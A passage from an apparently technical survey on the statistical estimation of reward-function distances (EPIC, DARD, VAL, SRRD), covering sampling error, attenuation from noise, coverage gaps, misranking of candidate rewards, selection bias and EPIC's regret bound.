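As of late 2026, no published theorem appears to bound the error of an estimated EPIC, DARD, STARC or SRRD distance in terms of the number of samples. Gleave and colleagues report confidence intervals from repeated runs. Skalse and colleagues explain how to estimate VAL by sampling but give no error bound.

The closest result is a theorem by Nyanhongo and colleagues that bounds the shaping left after canonicalization when a dataset lacks some transitions. They divide this leftover shaping by nZ, where n is the number of terms in the canonicalization and Z is the largest absolute reward. If M is the largest absolute potential, the ratio is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These limits do not include the sample size, so they do not show how fast the error falls with more data. SRRD's lower limit is also weaker evidence in its favor than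 it appears. It is lower than DARD's only because SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, and multiplying by nZ gives the same limit on the leftover shaping for both.

Other recent theorems about learning rewards from samples concern different quantities. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) bounds the Hausdorff distance between the set of all rewards that fit the players' true behavior and the set estimated from data. This distance is the largest gap between a member of either set and the nearest member of the other. The bound does not give the error in an estimated distance between two particular rewards.

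*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) bounds the sampling error of a training loss equal to the difference between a function's average on expert data and its average on the agent's data. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies when replacing any one sample changes the result only slightly. Applying it to the averaging batch would replace ln(4N_V/δ) with ln(2/δ) and halve the 0.24. But it would bound only how far the estimate is from its mean, which may differ from the true distance. It would also require a lower bound on σ that holds for every possible batch.

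*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to a training loss and extends the bound to all parameter settings at once. The proof covers the parameter space with a finite set of points, bounds the error at each point, and then accounts for the settings between them.

Reward distances need an extension like this when a researcher fits or selects a reward on the same samples used to measure its distance, because the bound of 0.24 holds only for rewards fixed before sampling. If the reward is a network with 1,000 parameters and the covering set has about 1,000 values for each, the logarithm in the bound grows from 15 to about 7,000, and the bound grows from 0.24 to about 5. The simple remedy is to draw fresh samples once the reward is final.

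### The typical error from the comparison batch

The comparison batch adds its own error even if every canonicalized value is exact. For n independent pairs of roughly normal values, a textbook formula gives the sample correlation a standard error of about (1 − ρ²)/√n. The Pearson distance D satisfies ρ = 1 − 2D², so 1 − ρ² equals 4D²(1 − D²). A small change in ρ changes D by 1/(4D) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

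standard error of D ≈ D(1 − D²)/√n.

The papers on reward distances do not state this formula, but it follows directly from the textbook one.

| True distance | n = 100 | n = 1,024 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.0021 |
| 0.7 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.0020 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |

The error is largest at a distance of 0.58 and is zero at distances of 0 and 1. With the 1,024 transitions used in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a true distance of 0.5 would typically give estimates between 0.48 and 0.52. Such estimates are precise enough to tell a good reward from an unrelated one, but not to separate two candidates whose distances differ by 0.01.

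The formula can greatly understate the error for sparse rewards, whose values are far from normally distributed. Suppose each of two canonicalized rewards is 1 on 1% of transitions and 0 on the rest, and half of the 1s coincide. Their distance is 0.5. A batch of 1,024 transitions contains only about ten 1s for each reward, of which about five coincide, and the estimate depends almost entirely on these few transitions. The standard error is about 0.07, six times what the formula gives.

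### Correlated steps and resampling

The formula also requires independent transitions, but most comparison batches come from rollouts (recorded runs of a policy), in which consecutive steps are similar. For example, a robot arm hardly moves in one time step, so the reward at step 101 is nearly the same as at step 100 and adds little information.

The effective sample size is the number of independent transitions that would give the same precision. Suppose that the correlation between canonicalized rewards k steps apart is φᵏ for both rewards. For roughly normal values, the effective size for estimating a correlation is then

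n·(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²).

With φ = 0.95, a batch of 32,768 consecutive steps is equivalent to about 1,700 independent transitions, and the standard error is 4.4 times larger than the table shows. Features that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as the position of the goal, can reduce the effective sample size further. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the batch contains only 33 goal positions.

Spreading the comparison batch over a longer rollout helps, because a redundant transition needs as many reward evaluations as an informative one. At φ = 0.95, taking every fiftieth step makes the transitions nearly independent. A batch of 32,768 then requires 1.6 million environment steps but no additional reward evaluations. Correlation is also a problem for the averaging batch if its states come from rollouts, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws.

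The bootstrap can estimate the error without a formula. A program resamples the dataset with replacement, recomputes the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The program has to resample units that are independent of each other. If it resamples single steps from a rollout, it treats 32,768 closely correlated steps as independent, and the interval comes out too narrow. Resampling whole episodes keeps the correlated steps together.

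Repeating the entire estimate with different random seeds is safer still, because each run then draws new comparison and averaging batches. Gleave and colleagues computed every EPIC distance with 30 seeds and bootstrapped the 30 results. For Episode Return Correlation, which has no averaging batch, they resampled the 131,072 episodes. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bootstraps over seeds, but for the number of episodes an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. The experiment used eight pairs of seeds, each with one seed for the environment and one for the learner. Each of 10,000 resamples drew whole pairs and recomputed the final result from the beginning.

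A confidence interval from 30 seeds describes the error of the mean of the 30 estimates. A single estimate should have an error about √30 ≈ 5.5 times larger. For a distance of 0.5, the formula gives a 95% interval about 0.0015 wide for the mean of 30 runs and 0.008 wide for a single run. Gleave and colleagues measured intervals in PointMass with an average width of 0.0023.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few seeds. With three, a resample consists entirely of the lowest result 1 time in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. If errors are equally likely in both directions, all three results fall on the same side of the true value a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 75% of the time.

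### Wrong reward values

Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that is the same in every run, such as a wrong value in a reward table. Gleave and colleagues proved how far one wrong value can move EPIC's canonicalizing terms, the part of the canonicalized reward that the program adds to R(s, a, s'). If the reward of a single triple (x, u, x') is wrong by h, the largest change in these terms over all transitions is

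h·(1 + γP(x))·P(u)·P(x'),

where P is the probability of a state or action in the distributions used for averaging. The product P(u)·P(x') is the weight of the triple in the average reward for leaving x. The part with γP(x) comes from the overall average, which the Pearson distance ignores.

In the nine-cell world, an error of 100 can shift these terms by 3.1, but only the 2.8 that comes from the average for leaving x affects the distance. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the averaging distributions should be broad, so that no single triple has much weight.

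This result leaves out the first term of the canonicalized reward, R(s, a, s'), which is off by the full 100 on the wrong triple itself. An error on a transition that the agent can make therefore affects the estimated distance mostly through the comparison batch. If the comparison batch contains only possible transitions, an error on an impossible triple affects the distance only through the averages. But if all 32 impossible triples out of a cell are 100 too high, the average for leaving that cell is 89 too high.

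VAL avoids impossible triples but depends on fitted value functions, whose errors can be large compared with the rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can lie anywhere between −100 and 100. Suppose the fitted value is 0.5 too low at s and 0.5 too high at the next state. These errors are small on that scale, but together they raise the canonicalized reward by almost 1, about twice the standard deviation assumed above. If the error is the same in both states, only 1% of it remains. The accuracy of VAL therefore depends mainly on how much the value error changes from one state to the next.

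### How noise pulls the estimate toward 0.71

Suppose that the program correlates X + E with Y + F, where X and Y are the correct canonicalized rewards. The errors E and F are independent of X, of Y and of each other. They add nothing to the covariance on average, but they increase both variances. The correlation therefore falls from ρ to λρ, where

λ = √(reliability of X + E × reliability of Y + F).

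Reliability is the share of a measured quantity's variance that is signal, so λ is the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. For the Pearson distance it means that

(estimated distance)² = λ·(true distance)² + (1 − λ)/2.

The squared estimate is a weighted average of the true squared distance and ½, the squared distance between uncorrelated rewards. This table shows the value the estimate approaches as the comparison batch grows.

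| True distance | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Noise causes the largest errors when the true distance is small. If noise makes up only 10% of the variance in both lists, two equivalent rewards appear to be 0.22 apart, although their true distance is 0. Using more comparison transitions, even a billion, would make the estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 0. If one list is exact and the other has 10% noise, the estimate is 0.16.

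For VAL, this noise can come from the value functions. If the fitted values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each state, and the correct canonicalized rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, then each list has a reliability of 0.67 in a deterministic environment. Two equivalent rewards then appear 0.41 apart in Pearson distance, or 0.81 on the L2 scale that runs from 0 to 2. Skalse and colleagues got a similar result in Reacher, where they estimated an L2 distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped version. They attribute it to noise but did not measure how much came from the value functions.

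Noise also arises when the program draws fresh averaging samples for each transition, as it does for DARD. With 16 random actions per state and a reward standard deviation of 0.5, each average would have a standard error of 0.125. Shaping would still cancel, but rewards with real differences would have noisy canonical forms. Taking more actions per state reduces this noise, but more comparison transitions do not.

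Some errors in a learned reward should count toward its distance from the true reward. If a reward network gives erratic outputs on transitions that the agent can make, an agent trained on the network will seek out the transitions with the highest outputs, so the errors are a real difference between the two rewards. Attenuation is a measurement problem only when the noise comes from the estimation procedure or from a noisy stand-in for the true reward.

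To estimate how much noise VAL adds, a researcher could fit two value functions to the same reward with different seeds and correlate the two canonicalized lists. If the errors are independent, this correlation estimates the reliability. Dividing the measured correlation between two rewards by λ then corrects for attenuation, as psychologists have long done for unreliable tests. The correction misses any error that both fits share, for example because the network is too small. Mistakes shared by two reward models can have the opposite effect from independent errors, making the models look closer to each other than their correct parts are.

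### Transitions outside the coverage distribution

An estimate can miss a real difference between two rewards if the difference occurs only on rare transitions. Suppose that two canonicalized rewards agree everywhere except on one transition in 10,000, where they differ by 20 standard deviations. The true distance is about 0.1, but nine out of ten batches of 1,024 transitions contain no such transition, and the estimate from those batches is exactly zero. Bootstrapping such a batch gives an interval from zero to zero. Even a batch of 32,768 independent transitions has about a 5% chance of missing a transition that occurs with a probability of 1 in 11,000.

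More data from the same source would eventually expose this difference, unless the source never produces the relevant transitions. Gleave and colleagues note that a state's reward has no effect on the distance if neither the coverage distribution nor the averaging distribution includes that state. They built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this problem in PointMaze, a task where the agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near a distant spot on the other side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. They estimated Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions.

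| Source of the transitions | Estimated distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.00002 to 0.00009 |
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.0035 to 0.035 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.381 to 0.414 |

The expert's rollouts almost never come near the false goal, so the estimate is close to zero and the interval is extremely narrow. The estimate is accurate for that coverage distribution but very misleading about how trained policies behave, because a trained agent seeks out the false goal even if the expert or a random policy rarely goes there. Policies trained on Mirage earned an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

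The upper end of the interval from the random policy is ten times its lower end, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimate. Some seeds probably reached the area near the false goal more often than others.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward appear far from the true reward. A reward that Gleave and colleagues learned by regression had an estimated distance of 0.036 from the true reward on random rollouts. When they confined the rollouts to a small square that excluded the goal, the estimate rose to 0.705, with an interval from 0.705 to 0.706.

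## When estimation error puts candidate rewards in the wrong order

Many people who use a reward distance only want to know which of several learned rewards is closest to the true reward. Badly biased estimates can still get this right. For example, if a method adds 0.2 to every distance, the order stays the same. But if two true distances are nearly equal, even very accurate estimates can put them in the wrong order, which is called a misranking.

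### Shared and candidate-specific noise

Noise in the canonicalized values multiplies each candidate's correlation with the true reward, ρ, by a factor λ between 0 and 1. If λ is the same for every candidate, the measured correlation λρ still rises with ρ, so the candidates stay in the correct order. With λ = 0.5, rewards at true distances of 0.3 and 0.5 have estimated distances of 0.54 and 0.61, which are both too high but still in the correct order.

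Part of λ is the same for all candidates as long as the program compares them with the same list of values for the true reward. Noise in that list, for example from a poorly fitted value function in VAL, lowers all the correlations by the same factor. Noise in a candidate's own list affects only that candidate, and it can reverse the order:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation | 0.9 | 0.6 |
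| True distance | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Measured correlation | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Measured distance | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Candidate A is much closer to the true reward, but candidate B ranks higher. When both correlations are positive, B ranks higher whenever λ_B/λ_A is greater than ρ_A/ρ_B. Here λ_B/λ_A is 1.8 and ρ_A/ρ_B is 1.5.

More transitions make the problem worse, because the estimates converge to values that are in the wrong order. The worse reward ranks higher about 80% of the time with a separate batch of 100 transitions for each candidate, and more than 99% of the time with batches of 1,024. Estimating λ for each candidate and dividing its estimated distance by λ corrects the order, giving 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. This check is especially important for VAL, because some rewards have value functions that are harder to fit than others.

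### Mistakes shared with a stand-in

Noise in a stand-in for the true reward is harmless only if it is unrelated to the candidates' own mistakes. Suppose that a stand-in has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. Candidate A has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and its mistakes are unrelated to the stand-in's. Its measured correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Candidate B has a correlation of only 0.7 with the true reward, but its mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the stand-in's, perhaps because both learned from the same data. Its measured correlation is

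0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × √(1 − 0.9²) × √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.79,

so the worse candidate wins again. The triangle inequality does guarantee the right order if the measured distances differ by more than twice the distance from the stand-in to the true reward. For this stand-in, that would take a gap of 0.45.

For tasks with no true reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models trained with different techniques or data. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. Shared mistakes weaken this argument too, because it fails if the same mistake led the methods to that result.

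### Coverage and the order of candidates

When samples miss some transitions, the estimated distance leaves out only the reward differences on those transitions, so it can favor one candidate over another. In the PointMaze experiment described earlier, random rollouts rank the deceptive Mirage reward ahead of the reward learned by regression. The 95% intervals do not overlap, so the order looks statistically secure. On the mixture of random and expert rollouts, however, the regression reward has a distance of 0.026, and Mirage's distance is much larger.

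The rollouts confined to a small square also change the order. The regression reward, at a distance of 0.705, now ranks below one learned from preferences, at 0.463, and neither interval is more than 0.002 wide.

### Near ties and shared batches

Even without bias, sampling error can reverse the order of two close candidates. Suppose the true distances are 0.30 and 0.33, and the program draws a separate batch of 100 transitions for each. The standard errors are 0.027 and 0.029, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(0.027² + 0.029²) = 0.040. The true gap of 0.03 is 0.75 standard errors, so the worse candidate gets the smaller estimated distance about 23% of the time.

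Testing both candidates on the same batch makes misranking less likely, because a batch that makes one look good by chance usually does the same for the other. If the two errors have correlation c, the variance of the difference falls by 2c times the product of the standard errors. With c = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.018 and the misranking rate is about 5%. Sharing a batch also saves computation, since the program canonicalizes the true reward only once.

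How large is c in practice? It depends on how similar the candidates are. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives a formula by Dunn and Clark for two correlations that share a variable:

c = [r₁₂(1 − r₁² − r₂²) − ½r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂²)] / [(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

Here r₁ and r₂ are the candidates' correlations with the true reward, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In the near tie, r₁ = 0.82 and r₂ = 0.78. For c to reach 0.8, r₁₂ must be about 0.92, as it might be for two versions of the same model. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, r₁₂ is r₁r₂ = 0.64 and c is only 0.32. In that case, the shared batch lowers the misranking rate from 23% to 18%.

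### How many transitions a given gap needs

Let g be the gap between the true distances D₁ and D₂. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of s/√n, where

s² = a² + b² − 2cab, with a = D₁(1 − D₁²) and b = D₂(1 − D₂²).

A misranking occurs when the error in the difference is larger than g and has the wrong sign. For roughly normal errors, the probability of this is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds g√n/s. Keeping it below 1% requires g√n/s to be at least z = 2.33, so

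n = (z·s/g)².

The next table applies this to a closer candidate at a true distance of 0.30. For separate batches, n is the size of each batch.

| | n for a gap of 0.03 | n for a gap of 0.01 | n for a gap of 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate batches | 970 | 8,300 | 90,000 |
| Shared batch, c = 0.32 | 660 | 5,600 | 61,000 |
| Shared batch, c = 0.8 | 200 | 1,700 | 18,000 |

The required number of transitions grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. These counts assume that transitions are independent and reward values are roughly normal. If consecutive steps are as closely correlated as in the robot-arm example (φ = 0.95), a rollout needs about 20 times as many steps. For the sparse rewards described earlier, the standard error was six times what the formula gives, so they would need 36 times as many transitions.

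Noise that all candidates share does not bias their order, but it increases the amount of data needed to rank them. With λ = 0.5 for both candidates, the gap between 0.30 and 0.33 shrinks to less than 0.01, so separate batches need about 21,000 transitions each instead of 970.

### Testing a difference

Checking whether two candidates' confidence intervals overlap can miss a clear difference between them. With a shared batch of 1,024 transitions, the 95% intervals in the near tie would typically run from 0.283 to 0.317 and from 0.312 to 0.348. These intervals overlap, but at c = 0.8 the gap between the two distances is more than five standard errors of the difference.

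Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, warn of the opposite mistake. Researchers often find that one correlation differs significantly from zero and another does not, and conclude that the two correlations differ from each other. Similarly, one reward may be significantly better than an unrelated reward (a distance of 0.71) and another not, even though the data do not show that the two rewards differ. The *cocor* software tests the difference between two correlations directly.

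García‐Pérez simulated ten such tests for correlations with a shared variable. Five had accurate false-alarm rates on normal data, and these five were about equally good at detecting real differences. Their power increased with the correlation between the two candidates. None was reliable under every kind of non-normal data. They did worst on lognormal data, which has a few very large values, and larger samples increased the errors. Rewards with rare, large values could cause the same problem, so for these it is safer to bootstrap the difference between the two distances, using the same resampled episodes for both.

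### Choosing the best of many candidates

A researcher who compares many candidates usually picks the one with the smallest estimated distance. That estimate tends to be too low, so the candidate looks better than it is. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis. One of their examples has three options with evenly spaced true values and independent, normal errors. The numbers below come from their 2007 correction, except for the last column, which converts them to reward distances with a standard error of 0.027.

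| Spacing, in standard errors | Chance of picking the best | Overstatement, in standard errors | Winner's distance is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.002 |

The effect grows with the number of candidates. Among 20 rewards that all have a true distance of 0.30, the lowest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors too low, at about 0.25. Using a shared batch reduces this bias, because an error common to all the candidates doesn't affect which one is selected. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the lowest estimate is on average about 0.28.

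Picking the smallest estimate is still reasonable when the standard errors are similar. When they differ, candidates with noisier estimates rank first too often. For example, 19 rewards might each have a true distance of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.005, while a sparse reward has a true distance of 0.32 and a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the sparse reward ranks first about one time in six, although its true distance is the largest of the 20.

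Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this selection. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) reports simulations based on a job-training experiment at 13 US sites. The usual estimate for the best-looking site was too high about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. The bias also affects the rest of a ranking, and *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimates near the bottom of a league table tend to be too low. In a ranking by reward distance, the last-placed candidates therefore tend to look farther from the true reward than they are.

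One solution is to choose the winner on one part of the data and measure it on the rest. In the job-training simulations, choosing with only half the data reduced the average effect of the selected site by more than 25%. This loss can often be avoided with reward distances, because a simulator can generate a new batch to measure the winner after the whole first batch is used to choose it.

With a fixed dataset, correcting the interval for selection may be better. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed corrected intervals for the winner, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds reasonably narrow intervals for the runners-up. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) give another correction in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* and name the top models on leaderboards as one use for it. These methods correct the winner's estimated value but do not show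 whether the selected candidate is the best one.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Comparing every pair of candidates increases the chance of finding a false difference. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would report at least one false difference more than half the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps that chance below 5% by testing each pair at the 5% level divided by the number of pairs. With 45 pairs, each interval extends 3.26 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96.

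Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, show how to turn such intervals into a range of possible ranks for each candidate. Their applications are in economics, but the method also works for reward distances:

1. Estimate the difference in distance for every pair of candidates.
2. Make the intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true differences at the same time.
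3. For each candidate, count how many others are clearly closer to the true reward (b) and how many are clearly farther away (w). A difference is clear if its interval excludes zero.
4. With k candidates, the possible ranks run from b + 1 to k − w.

If all the intervals are correct, b candidates really are closer, so the candidate cannot rank higher than b + 1. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

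Suppose a program compares five rewards on a shared batch of 1,024 transitions, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.32. Five rewards form ten pairs, so the Bonferroni intervals extend 2.81 standard errors to either side, which is between 0.025 and 0.034, depending on the pair.

| Estimated distance | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible ranks | 1 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

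The best and worst candidates are clear. The data separate 0.30 from 0.34, but they cannot separate either of them from 0.32.

In step 2, Mogstad and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest error among all the pairs is likely to be. The bootstrap accounts for correlated errors, so the method works with shared batches. They also describe a refinement that removes the pairs already settled and tests the rest with narrower intervals. Ranking a single candidate requires only the k − 1 intervals that involve it. The method can also produce a shortlist of candidates that might be among the best few. The free software *csranks* (Morgen and Wilhelm, 2024) computes confidence sets for ranks.

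A more obvious method is to resample the data, rank the candidates each time, and report the middle 95% of each candidate's ranks. Mogstad and colleagues prove that this fails when three or more candidates tie. They define a candidate's rank as one plus the number of strictly better candidates, so 100 equally good candidates all have a true rank of 1. But most of them rarely come first in the resampled rankings, so their intervals exclude rank 1. As the number of tied candidates grows, the probability that the interval contains the true rank falls to zero.

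A long ranking may contain very little information. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked US commuting zones by income mobility, the confidence sets for the ranks were fairly narrow for the 50 most populous zones, but when all zones were ranked, the researchers could rarely tell whether a place had high or low mobility. A leaderboard with hundreds of similar reward models could have the same problem. Confidence sets also account only for sampling error. In the reversal example above, with a large enough batch, candidate B's confidence set would contain only rank 1, even though that rank is wrong.

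### Ranking the algorithms that produced the rewards

So far, each candidate has been one finished reward function, but researchers often want to know which learning algorithm produces better rewards. Skalse and colleagues note that such comparisons can depend heavily on the experimental setup. An algorithm produces a different reward each time it runs, because the network's random initial weights and the training data vary. Measuring one of these rewards on more transitions gives no information about the others.

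Suppose two algorithms produce rewards with average distances of 0.30 and 0.33, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. A researcher trains one reward with each algorithm. Even if both distances are measured exactly, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071, and the worse algorithm's reward ranks first about 34% of the time. Estimating the distances from only 100 transitions per reward raises this to about 36%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the training runs. Reducing the misranking rate to 1% would take about 30 runs of each algorithm.

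Those runs should also use different datasets. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.05 combines a standard deviation of 0.04 between datasets with one of 0.03 between runs on the same dataset. If each algorithm has a single dataset of its own, the misranking rate is still about 30% even with 100 runs per algorithm. Training both algorithms on the same datasets works better because, as with a shared batch, any effect of the data that is the same for both algorithms cancels.

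Gleave and colleagues used 30 seeds for each EPIC distance they report, but all 30 evaluate the same trained reward, so the spread across seeds does not include variation between training runs. For the rewards learned in PointMaze, the intervals are within 1% of the estimated distance, yet another training run might have given a quite different reward. They say their goal was to evaluate distances, not learning algorithms.

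They also ran adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from demonstrations, with five seeds and kept the run with the highest true return. They acknowledge that this favors AIRL. AIRL still did worse than the other methods, so the selection does not explain its poor result, but it could have changed the ranking if the methods had been closer. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five runs is on average 0.058 closer to the true reward than a typical run, which is about twice the gap between the two algorithms above.

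Keeping the best run is fair if users of the algorithm would do the same, but it can change which algorithm is better. Suppose one algorithm has an average distance of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an average of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The first is better for someone who trains a single reward, but the second is better for someone who trains five and can identify the closest, because the expected distances are then 0.28 and 0.24.

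## What an estimated distance says about regret

A correct ranking by distance is useful only if the closer reward also leads to better behavior. Several theorems link distance to regret, but they differ in which policies they cover, how they scale regret, and whether they also show that a large distance means high regret.

### EPIC's regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved a bound for finite environments with a discount below 1. If an agent follows the optimal policy for a reward R_B instead of the one for R_A, its regret under R_A is at most

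16K·‖R_A‖₂·D/(1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance between the rewards, and ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of R_A over the coverage distribution. K measures how much the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. It is the smallest number such that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

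K is never below 1 and is often far higher. In the nine-cell world, the agent always starts in the center, so a deterministic optimal policy makes one particular first move with probability 1. If the coverage distribution gives each of the 324 triples probability 1/324, K is 324.

The proof has four steps:

1. Standardize both canonicalized rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The root-mean-square difference between them is then 2D, so the mean absolute difference is at most 2D.
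2. At each time step, a policy makes any given transition with at most K times its coverage probability, so its expected rewards under the two functions differ by at most 2KD. Summed over all steps with discounting, its two returns differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ).
3. Take the optimal policy for R_A and score it under R_B instead. Its return falls by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). The optimal policy for R_B scores at least as well under R_B, and scoring that policy under R_A costs at most the same amount again. The regret for the standardized rewards is therefore at most 4KD/(1 − γ).
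4. Undo the standardization by multiplying by σ_A, the standard deviation of the canonicalized R_A. The canonicalized reward is a sum of four terms, none larger than ‖R_A‖₂ in root mean square, so σ_A is at most 4‖R_A‖₂. This gives the factor of 16.

The last step is unnecessary, because a program that computes the distance also computes σ_A. Without that step, the bound is 4K·σ_A·D/(1 − γ), which is tighter.

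In continuous environments, an optimal policy may make only transitions that have zero probability under the coverage distribution. In that case, no finite K exists, and the rewards could differ on those transitions without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards change gradually between nearby transitions, and replace K with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

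### How small the distance has to be

Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that ‖R_A‖₂ is 1. Returns then lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2/(1 − γ). The published bound adds information only if it is below this maximum, which requires the distance D to be below 1/(8K). With K = 10, D must be below 0.0125. A useful guarantee, such as regret of at most 10% of the maximum, requires D to be ten times smaller, at most 0.00125.

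| K | Published bound is informative below | Published bound guarantees 10% below | Tighter bound with σ_A = 0.5 guarantees 10% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0125 | 0.00125 | 0.01 |
| 324 | 0.00039 | 0.000039 | 0.00031 |

Few learned rewards are close enough to the true reward for the published bound on regret to be informative. The reward that Gleave and colleagues learned by regression in PointMaze had a distance of 0.026 on the mixture of rollouts. At that distance, the bound would be informative in a finite task only if K were below 4.8.

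These thresholds apply to the true distance, so an estimate plus its error ε must be below them. For K = 10 and the 10% guarantee, that sum must be under 0.00125. The worst-case error bound for the averaging batch, derived earlier, was 0.24 with 32,768 pairs. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.9 billion pairs.

The actual error is much smaller when two rewards are nearly equivalent. EPIC applies the same averaging batch to both rewards, so most of the error is common to the two lists and cancels. Gleave and colleagues estimated distances below 0.001 for equivalent rewards in PointMass. The errors do not cancel this way if a program draws fresh averaging samples for each transition. If independent noise makes up 0.03% of the variance in both lists, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards is 0.0125.

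Rare disagreements are harder to handle, because a batch that misses them gives an estimate of zero. Suppose two standardized rewards differ by one standard deviation on a share p of transitions and are equal on the rest. Their distance is about √p/2, so a distance of 0.0125 means they differ on one transition in 1,600. A batch must contain about 4,800 independent transitions to have a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. A threshold of 0.00125 requires about 480,000 transitions, and the threshold of 0.000039 in the last row of the table requires about 500 million.

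### Canonicalizing and comparing on different transitions

Step 1 treats the EPIC distance as half the root-mean-square difference between the canonicalized rewards after dividing each by its size, without subtracting its mean. This is exact only if each canonicalized reward has a mean of zero. The canonicalization formula guarantees a zero mean only if the comparison transitions come from the same distribution used to compute its averages, with s, a and s' drawn independently. In the three-room world with equal weights, the mean is zero over all 18 triples but 0.5 over the six possible transitions.

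Skalse and colleagues point out that using different distributions breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. The distance is still a pseudometric, and shaping and scaling still don't affect it. But the regret bound can fail if the program measures ‖R_A‖₂ on the comparison transitions, as an example in the three-room world shows.

Suppose two rewards both give 10,000 to the impossible triple (2, stay, 3). For going from room 2 to room 3, the first gives 9 and the second gives −9. Both give 0 to everything else. If the program averages over all triples but compares the rewards only on the six possible transitions, the distance is 0.0023. The shared reward of 10,000 enters the average for leaving room 2 and dominates both canonicalized rewards, so the difference between 9 and −9 hardly changes the distance. On the six possible transitions, K is 6 and ‖R_A‖₂ is 3.7, so with γ = 0.9 the published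 formula gives a maximum regret of 8.0, but the actual regret from room 1 is 29.9. The optimal policy for the first reward circles through the rooms, while the optimal policy for the second never goes from room 2 to room 3.

The theory's condition that s and s' be independent conflicts with the practical advice. Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving implausible transitions out of the coverage distribution, which lowers K, but s and s' are hardly ever independent in a distribution of real transitions. In their own PointMaze experiments, they took the comparison transitions from rollouts, so the condition did not hold.

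The tighter bound avoids the problem. In a task that never ends, subtracting the mean from every reward changes all returns by the same amount, so steps 1 to 3 work for any comparison distribution. In the example, σ_A is about 914 and the tighter bound is about 500, which is correct but too loose to be useful. A σ_A that is very large compared with the rewards on possible transitions suggests that impossible transitions are dominating the comparison.

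Nyanhongo and colleagues derive a similar regret bound for SRRD, while Wulfe and colleagues give none for DARD.

### Sound and complete distances

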